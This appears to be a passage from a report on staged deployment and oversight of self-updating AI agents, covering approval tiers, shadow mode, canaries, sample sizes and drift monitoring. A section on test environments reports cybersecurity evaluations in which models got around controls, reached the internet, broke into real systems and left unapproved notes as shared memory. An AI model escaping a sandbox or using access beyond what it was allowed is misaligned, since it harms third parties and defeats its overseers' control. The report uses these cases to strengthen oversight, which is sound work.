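Risk tiers reserve people's attention for updates that could do serious or lasting damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation where recovery would be difficult. But tiers don't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi sorted agents' actions into five classes by how far someone could reverse them, and applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a policy that distinguished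 only between reading and writing. People can also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When one of them reviewed 148 classifications with an AI assistant, he kept 75 and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

A separate approving authority prevents an agent, or the team that benefits from its updates, from relaxing its own limits. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), an unreviewed draft, states the principle that an agent may propose wider permissions but should not grant them to itself. The shop could combine this with tiers:

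| Update | Who approves it |
| --- | --- |
| A prompt or memory rule within existing refund limits, with the old version saved and the judge's strength measured | The platform, with a supervisor checking a weekly sample |
| A new skill that contacts customers or pays them | A supervisor, before release |
| New weights, or a permanent deletion | A supervisor and an engineer |
| Wider permissions, or a change to the verifier or the rollback procedure | Someone outside the team that runs the agent |

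Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Wang and Qi's rule requires a known σ for an automatic verifier but not for the person who takes over when that verifier is too weak. The shop can calculate a reviewer's σ with the same formula by secretly adding ten known bad updates and ten known good ones to the queue. A reviewer who approves nine of the good updates and rejects six of the bad ones scores 0.52, and one who approves all twenty scores 0.

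## How to widen deployment stage by stage

Once the shop has saved its old version and decided who approves updates, it can start using the new refund rule with real customers. Lonkar describes this process as a state machine, in which an update is in one of four states and advances only when it meets a set condition. A frozen update starts as a candidate. It becomes audit-passed when it meets the declared target and every constraint. It then enters the canary, where it does a limited amount of real work, and becomes committed if it meets criteria the operator fixed beforehand. If it fails the audit or the canary, the shop keeps the old version or returns to it.

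Some audits are inconclusive because the sample is too small to show either a gain or a loss. The incumbent stays in that case too, but Lonkar recommends logging the result separately from a rejection. A rejected update needs changing, while an inconclusive one may only need a larger audit.

Shadow mode is not one of the four states. Lonkar suggests it, or approval of each action, for agents that can alter records or set off other processes. The refund agent can do both, so the shop adds a shadow stage before the canary. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, the stages could look like this:

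| Stage | Entry condition | Limit on exposure | What the shop measures | Stop condition | Who may stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen candidate | A saved copy with its own hash | Sealed old disputes, on a machine with no route to customers or the internet | The declared target and constraints | Any attempt to reach an outside system | The audit team, or an automatic block |
| Audit passed | The candidate meets the target and every constraint | None, while it waits for approval | Whether the model, tools and data are still the ones in the audit | A change in any of them | The release manager |
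| Shadow mode | A test shows that the block on emails and payments works | All conversations for a week, with no effect on customers | Disagreements with the incumbent, errors, delays and cost | Any email or payment that gets out | The engineer on duty |
| Canary | Staff can explain every serious disagreement, and the rollback drill has worked | 5% of customers for seven days, $50 per refund and $8,000 in total | Wrong refunds, complaints and payouts, for both versions | 20 failures in the first 1,000 conversations, the payout limit, or one forbidden action | An automatic switch, or any supervisor |
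| Wider use | The canary meets its criteria, and late complaints have had time to arrive | 25%, 50% and then all customers, for at least a week each | The same measures, and repeat claims | The same kinds of limit, scaled to the traffic | The same people |

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence, recommended by Ponduru, with an independent review between the canary and wider release. The shop could ask someone outside the agent's team to do the review, since the team may be keen to move to the next stage.

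### When the test environment is itself a live exposure

The first stage assumes that a candidate on a test machine can't affect anyone, but events at two AI companies in 2026 show that this can fail. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

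Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI's models, which had exploited unknown security flaws, Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

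Neither report describes an agent that revised its own prompts, tools or weights, so these were not self-evolving agents. OpenAI's agents did leave notes that agents in other runs could use, which gave them a shared memory that nobody had approved. The incidents matter here because they happened during tests, which an operator may protect less than a release. Both companies ran these tests without all the safeguards they use for released models. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt of its public product.

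The incidents also took time to discover. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and it found them in July. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

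A test therefore needs an exposure limit and someone with the authority to stop it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The shop could use the same rule in its canary, so that a supervisor who isn't sure what is happening stops the agent before investigating.

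### What it costs to correct a biased evaluator

An update passes Lonkar's audit only if its gain is still large enough after two deductions:

measured gain − allowance for sampling error − highest plausible evaluator bias ≥ smallest gain that counts

The operator estimates the evaluator's bias by having a trusted reference, such as a panel of reviewers, score a separate sample of the same kind of tasks. The operator has to do this for each candidate, because an update that changes the agent's style may also change how much the evaluator overrates the agent.

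Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with no real agent. The simulation ran 3,000 campaigns of ten updates under each set of conditions. Each update was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or harmful, with a loss of 0.10. The smallest gain that counted was 0.05. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, the harmful ones seemed to gain 0.15. A rule that ignored the bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, while Lonkar's rule accepted none.

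When the bias was 0.10 or less, the rule that ignored it accepted no harmful updates either, so correcting for the bias had a drawback and no benefit. Lonkar's rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates with 5,000 observations in each sample, but all of them with 20,000.

The correction also fails if the operator estimates the bias on the wrong tasks. Lonkar simulated an evaluator with a bias of 0.25 in the audit but only 0.05 in the sample used to estimate it. The rule then accepted a harmful update in every campaign. The shop would make this mistake if it checked its judge on easy disputes and then audited the agent on difficult ones.

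Few operators could collect and score enough data to use the full method. In one of Lonkar's examples, an operator wants to be almost certain of accepting an update that exceeds the minimum gain by 0.10. The first update needs about 85,000 observations for each measure, and the trusted reference has to score about 68,000 of them. The hundredth update needs about 232,000 observations for each measure. The formula is cautious, so smaller samples may be enough, but where an executable check exists that needs no such correction, it takes much less work.

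### What shadow mode can and cannot show

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends shadow mode to find out how often the agent meets unfamiliar cases and whether it leaks private information. The records can become tests for later versions. Live timing can also expose faults: in the staged robot upgrades described earlier, Qin and colleagues found that isolated tests missed every case in which a new skill kept retrying an action, while shadow mode revealed them.

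The shadow stage has to be long enough for the faults that matter to appear. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes a system of several agents that reorganises itself while running. The system tests each new arrangement in shadow mode on five tasks, which doubles the number of model calls during those tasks. An arrangement that fails one task in five has a 33% chance of completing all five. Five tasks can reveal a version that hardly works, but they are poor evidence of a small improvement.

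Shadow mode works best when each decision is independent of the others. It can mislead when the candidate's action would have changed what came next. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel. The incumbent asks for her address, while the candidate would have asked whether a neighbour took the parcel in. She sees and answers only the incumbent's question, so from then on the candidate is responding to a conversation it would not have had. If the two versions would send different messages at 10% of turns, 41% of their conversations will have diverged by the end of the fifth turn. The shop can compare the versions on the first decision that differs, but it shouldn't treat the rest of the log as the candidate's performance.

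The same problem can arise within a single decision. If the incumbent pays a refund a second before the candidate looks up the order, the candidate sees that the customer has already been refunded and refuses the request. The log then records a disagreement that the test caused. The shop can prevent this by giving both versions the same copy of the records.

If a trial blocks an action, such as sending an email, by returning an error, the candidate may spend the whole trial retrying. Returning a simulated confirmation instead lets it continue, but the test then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

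### Limiting the canary

Lonkar lists customers, tools, data, number of tool calls, running time and budget as things a canary can restrict besides traffic. These limits matter because a canary that serves only 5% of customers could still lose a lot of money. A faulty rule that gives a $50 refund in each of 500 daily conversations could pay out $25,000 in a day, but the separate limit stops it at $8,000.

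*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, recommends starting an agent on live actions that are frequent, reversible and automatically testable. Frequent actions provide evidence quickly, and reversible ones limit the damage in the meantime. The shop could first let the candidate issue store credit, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it, and allow cash refunds later.

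Each customer should deal with only one version. Otherwise, a customer who writes twice might get different answers, and the shop couldn't tell which version caused her complaint. The shop should also choose at random which customers get the update. If it picks only volunteers or its most patient customers, the canary may go well for reasons unrelated to the update.

### Why the candidate has to stay frozen

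If the agent writes a new refund rule each night, a five-day canary covers five versions, with about 500 conversations each. The combined 2,500 conversations describe a mix of versions that the shop will never release. Lonkar therefore treats each version changed this way as a new candidate that must start again with an audit.

During the canary, the agent can save proposed lessons separately for the next candidate. It may also need to remember what a customer told it yesterday, as a record of her case rather than a rule for treating other customers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that separates these two kinds of memory. It keeps short-term context for the current task, but longer-lasting knowledge must go into a numbered version that passes an evaluation first.

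An operator who can't freeze the agent can instead test the whole updating process. The claim becomes "customers do better when the agent keeps updating itself under these rules" instead of "this version is better". The rules must stay the same throughout the trial, and the result doesn't show that any particular version is safe. Lonkar would require a separate justification for letting an agent learn during a canary.

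### How many runs a canary needs

In the canary, each customer gets only one version, so the shop can't use the paired test that it used on old disputes. It has to compare two groups, which usually takes more cases. Suppose the incumbent fails in 1% of conversations and the shop wants to know whether the candidate fails in 2%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the approximate number is:

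runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 2,300 runs for each version. If the candidate gets 5% of 10,000 daily conversations, collecting them takes nearly five days. Smaller differences take much longer:

| Rise in failures | Runs per version | Time at 500 runs a day |
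| --- | --- | --- |
| From 5% to 10% | 430 | Less than a day |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 | Nearly five days |
| From 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | More than two weeks |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | Nearly seven weeks |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a canary at 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At this shop, that would be 500 to 2,000 runs. With 500 runs per version, the shop would detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% only about a quarter of the time. A short canary can catch broken tools and other obvious faults, but passing one is weak evidence that the failure rate has not doubled.

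The calculation assumes independent runs, but conversations with the same customer tend to be similar. In LinkedIn's trial, this similarity multiplied the required sample size by up to 1.5. At the shop, the same factor would raise the requirement from 2,300 runs to 3,450, which would take about seven days to collect. A full week also includes the weekend, when customers may ask for different things. However, the incumbent handles 9,500 conversations a day, and comparing against all of them would cut the number of runs the candidate needs by about a third, from 2,300 to roughly 1,600 if the runs are independent.

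The shop also has to allow for problems that surface late. If wrong refunds usually take 30 days to show up in the accounts, a seven-day canary will end before anyone sees most of them. The shop can keep the candidate at 5% during those 30 days, or return to the incumbent while it waits. Moving to 25% on day eight would expose more customers before the evidence arrived.

Staff will want to look at the results before the week is over, which creates the problem of repeated looks described earlier. They can avoid it by stopping the candidate once it reaches 20 failures. At the normal failure rate of 1%, the chance of reaching that limit within 1,000 conversations is below half a percent, however often staff check, because the count of failures can only rise. A candidate that fails 5% of the time will reach the limit after about 400 conversations, within the first day. Staff can use the full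 comparison at the end of the week to look for smaller differences.

### Failures too rare or too grave to count

Some failures are too rare for a canary to detect. If the candidate handles 2,300 conversations without sending one customer's address to another, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 0.13%, by the same calculation as for the robot's grip. Once it handled all 10,000 daily conversations, that rate would mean 13 disclosures a day. Anthropic's six runs made up about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. If incidents were spread evenly, a sample of 2,300 runs would have had a 91% chance of containing none.

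Other failures are too grave to let happen even once for the sake of evidence. Lonkar recommends keeping such events out of the average score and giving them their own hard constraints. The shop can do this in several ways:

- Remove the permission. An agent that can't open other customers' records can't disclose their addresses.
- Require approval for each action that could do serious harm.
- Count blocked attempts. If the candidate tries to open a forbidden record and the software refuses, nobody is hurt, but the shop knows that the agent will try.
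- Create the dangerous situation on purpose in a test, with invented customers, instead of waiting for it to occur.
- Stop at the first occurrence, without waiting for statistical significance.

A canary without a serious failure doesn't justify removing these protections, because the protections may have prevented one. Before giving the agent a new permission, the shop needs evidence of how the agent behaves with that permission. The survey of service operations similarly argues that promotion should depend on the authority an agent has already exercised, not on its model's capability.

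### How the five settings differ

| Setting | Main evidence | Delay before errors show | Reversibility | First live stage | Condition for widening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | Hidden tests, regressions and maintainers' reviews | Minutes for a failed test, weeks for a hidden fault | High for code, lower for payments and data that the code has changed | Patches to one low-risk program, with a maintainer approving each | No rise in reversed patches after the declared waiting period |
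| Persistent digital agents | Replays, backtests and a frozen copy as the control | Hours to months | High for drafts, low for sent messages and payments | A small share of customers, with limits on spending and permissions | Failures within the limit after late complaints have arrived |
| Science | Proofs, unseen data, replication and expert review | Minutes for a computation, months for an experiment | A team can withdraw a finding, but not recover the time that others spent on it | A few inexpensive experiments that a scientist has approved | More findings that survive replication, at the same budget |
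| Robotics | Simulation, then supervised physical trials | Seconds for a collision, weeks for wear | High for software, none for an injury | Slow movements with a person at the stop button | Enough trials of one frozen version to meet the declared failure limit |
| Healthcare | Old records from several hospitals, then a silent trial | Days to years | Often none for harm to a patient | Advice that a clinician checks before acting | No rise in serious errors in any patient group, and evidence on outcomes for major changes |

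Most of these differences depend on how long errors take to appear and whether they can be reversed. A software team can start a live trial early if errors show quickly and the program handles nothing important. A clinic that used a canary to test whether an agent misses cancer would find the missed cases only after treatment came too late for those patients. It therefore needs more evidence before the first live stage, and a clinician between the agent and the patient afterwards. For high-risk uses in clinical and research software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode first. Features that influence what users do can then have a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance.

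The stages depend on more than the setting. A coding agent that maintains insulin pump software needs the caution used in healthcare, while a clinical agent that only reformats appointment letters could move through the stages faster.

### Moving from a canary to wider use

Increasing a candidate's share of traffic can expose faults that don't appear at a small share. A candidate that offers more replacements may never run the warehouse out of stock while serving 5% of customers, but it might do so within days at 50%. The shop therefore increases the share in steps and checks the limits again at each one.

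A half-and-half split is useful late in the process because it gives both versions the same number of customers while keeping many people on the old one. LinkedIn ran such a trial for two weeks on live support traffic, assigning each user to either its existing agent, which had a handwritten prompt, or a new system that revises its own prompt. The new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical questions without passing the user to a person, up from 33.7% with the existing agent, and 66.6% of requests to cancel a service, up from 61.9%. On a separate labelled set, with 356 decisions for each version, it sent 68.8% of users to the right support team, up from 38.2%. Complaints, delays, satisfaction scores and several other measures did not get worse.

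This evidence is unusually good because it comes from real users and a random split. But the new system also searched help articles differently, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from self-evolution. The new system included the updating process, which usually runs weekly, so the result may reflect that process over two weeks rather than one frozen prompt. LinkedIn had planned to run the trial for four weeks but stopped after two, using a statistical correction for checking the results repeatedly. That correction is appropriate for the measured outcomes, but a shorter trial provides less evidence about slow effects.

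LinkedIn also tried new ways of running the agent on new, low-traffic services before extending them to established ones. This gave the company time to find faults in its evaluation as well as in the agent. But a new service may attract different users, so the established service still needs its own trial.

### Monitoring after wide release

A committed update can become unsuitable as conditions change. For example, customers may start to ask about other products, or the courier may change its records. This is called drift, and operators can look for it in the agent's behavior as well as its results. Qi and colleagues suggest monitoring the mix of tools that the agent calls. If the shop's agent used to check the courier's record in 90% of missing-parcel cases and now does so in 70%, staff should find out why before the accounts show a loss. Qi and colleagues add that operators have to remove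 private details from the logs, or the monitoring itself will leak them.

Drift monitoring can raise false alarms and miss slow changes. Lonkar therefore treats it as a reason to reassess the agent, not as proof that the audit's guarantees still hold. Unless the update fixes a serious danger, the shop can leave a random 2% of customers on the old version for a few months. This control group, like the frozen copy in a replay, can help find the cause of an alarm.

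Scheduled re-audits are meant to find changes that trigger no alarm. Every three months, the shop could have staff decide 200 recent disputes without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their decisions with the agent's. It should also run the reference, the fixed earlier version of the agent that it uses to detect slow decline. If the reference becomes too old to be useful, Lonkar requires the shop to test the new one against it before replacing it. The permitted losses add up with each replacement. If the shop allows a loss of two points against the current reference and has replaced the reference three times, allowing one point each time, the agent could be five points worse than the original.

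Qin and colleagues' robot simulations give a rough idea of how much monitoring improves safety. They estimated that the share of new versions that led to unsafe behaviour when activated would have risen from zero to 10.4% without monitoring after release, and to 6.2% without shadow mode. They calculated these figures from logs of the full process, and reruns of part of the experiment gave similar results.

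*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* treats promotion as a decision that the operator can reverse at any time. It recommends watching how often people overrule the agent, how often it declines to act and how often the operator has to roll it back. The shop should decide in advance which events send the agent back, and how far:

| Event | Where the agent returns | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
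| It changes its own prompt, memory rules or tools | Frozen candidate | The audit covered another version |
| The provider replaces the underlying model | Frozen candidate | The same prompt may produce different behaviour |
| The courier stops collecting signatures | A new audit on recent disputes | The old disputes no longer represent the work |
| More of its actions lack support in the records | Shadow mode | Staff need to find the cause without exposing customers |
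| Part of the monitoring stops working | Shadow mode | The shop can no longer see whether the limits hold |
| It gains permission to pay larger refunds | Canary, after a test of the new permission | Nobody has seen it use that permission |
| It takes a forbidden action | Out of use, with the incumbent restored | The next version has to begin as a new candidate |

An agent that keeps returning to an earlier stage may need a pause. The system in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* waits five minutes after a rollback before trying another change and doubles the wait after each further consecutive rollback, up to an hour. These waits suit a system whose tasks take seconds, but for a refund rule with delayed complaints, the equivalent wait would be weeks.

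An agent needs a fallback for when the operator can't return to an earlier version, for example because the provider has retired the model it used. LinkedIn's system can pass users to human support when its AI components fail, or redirect searches to a set of articles known to be safe. When a faulty search index took hours to rebuild, this redirection restored the service within minutes.
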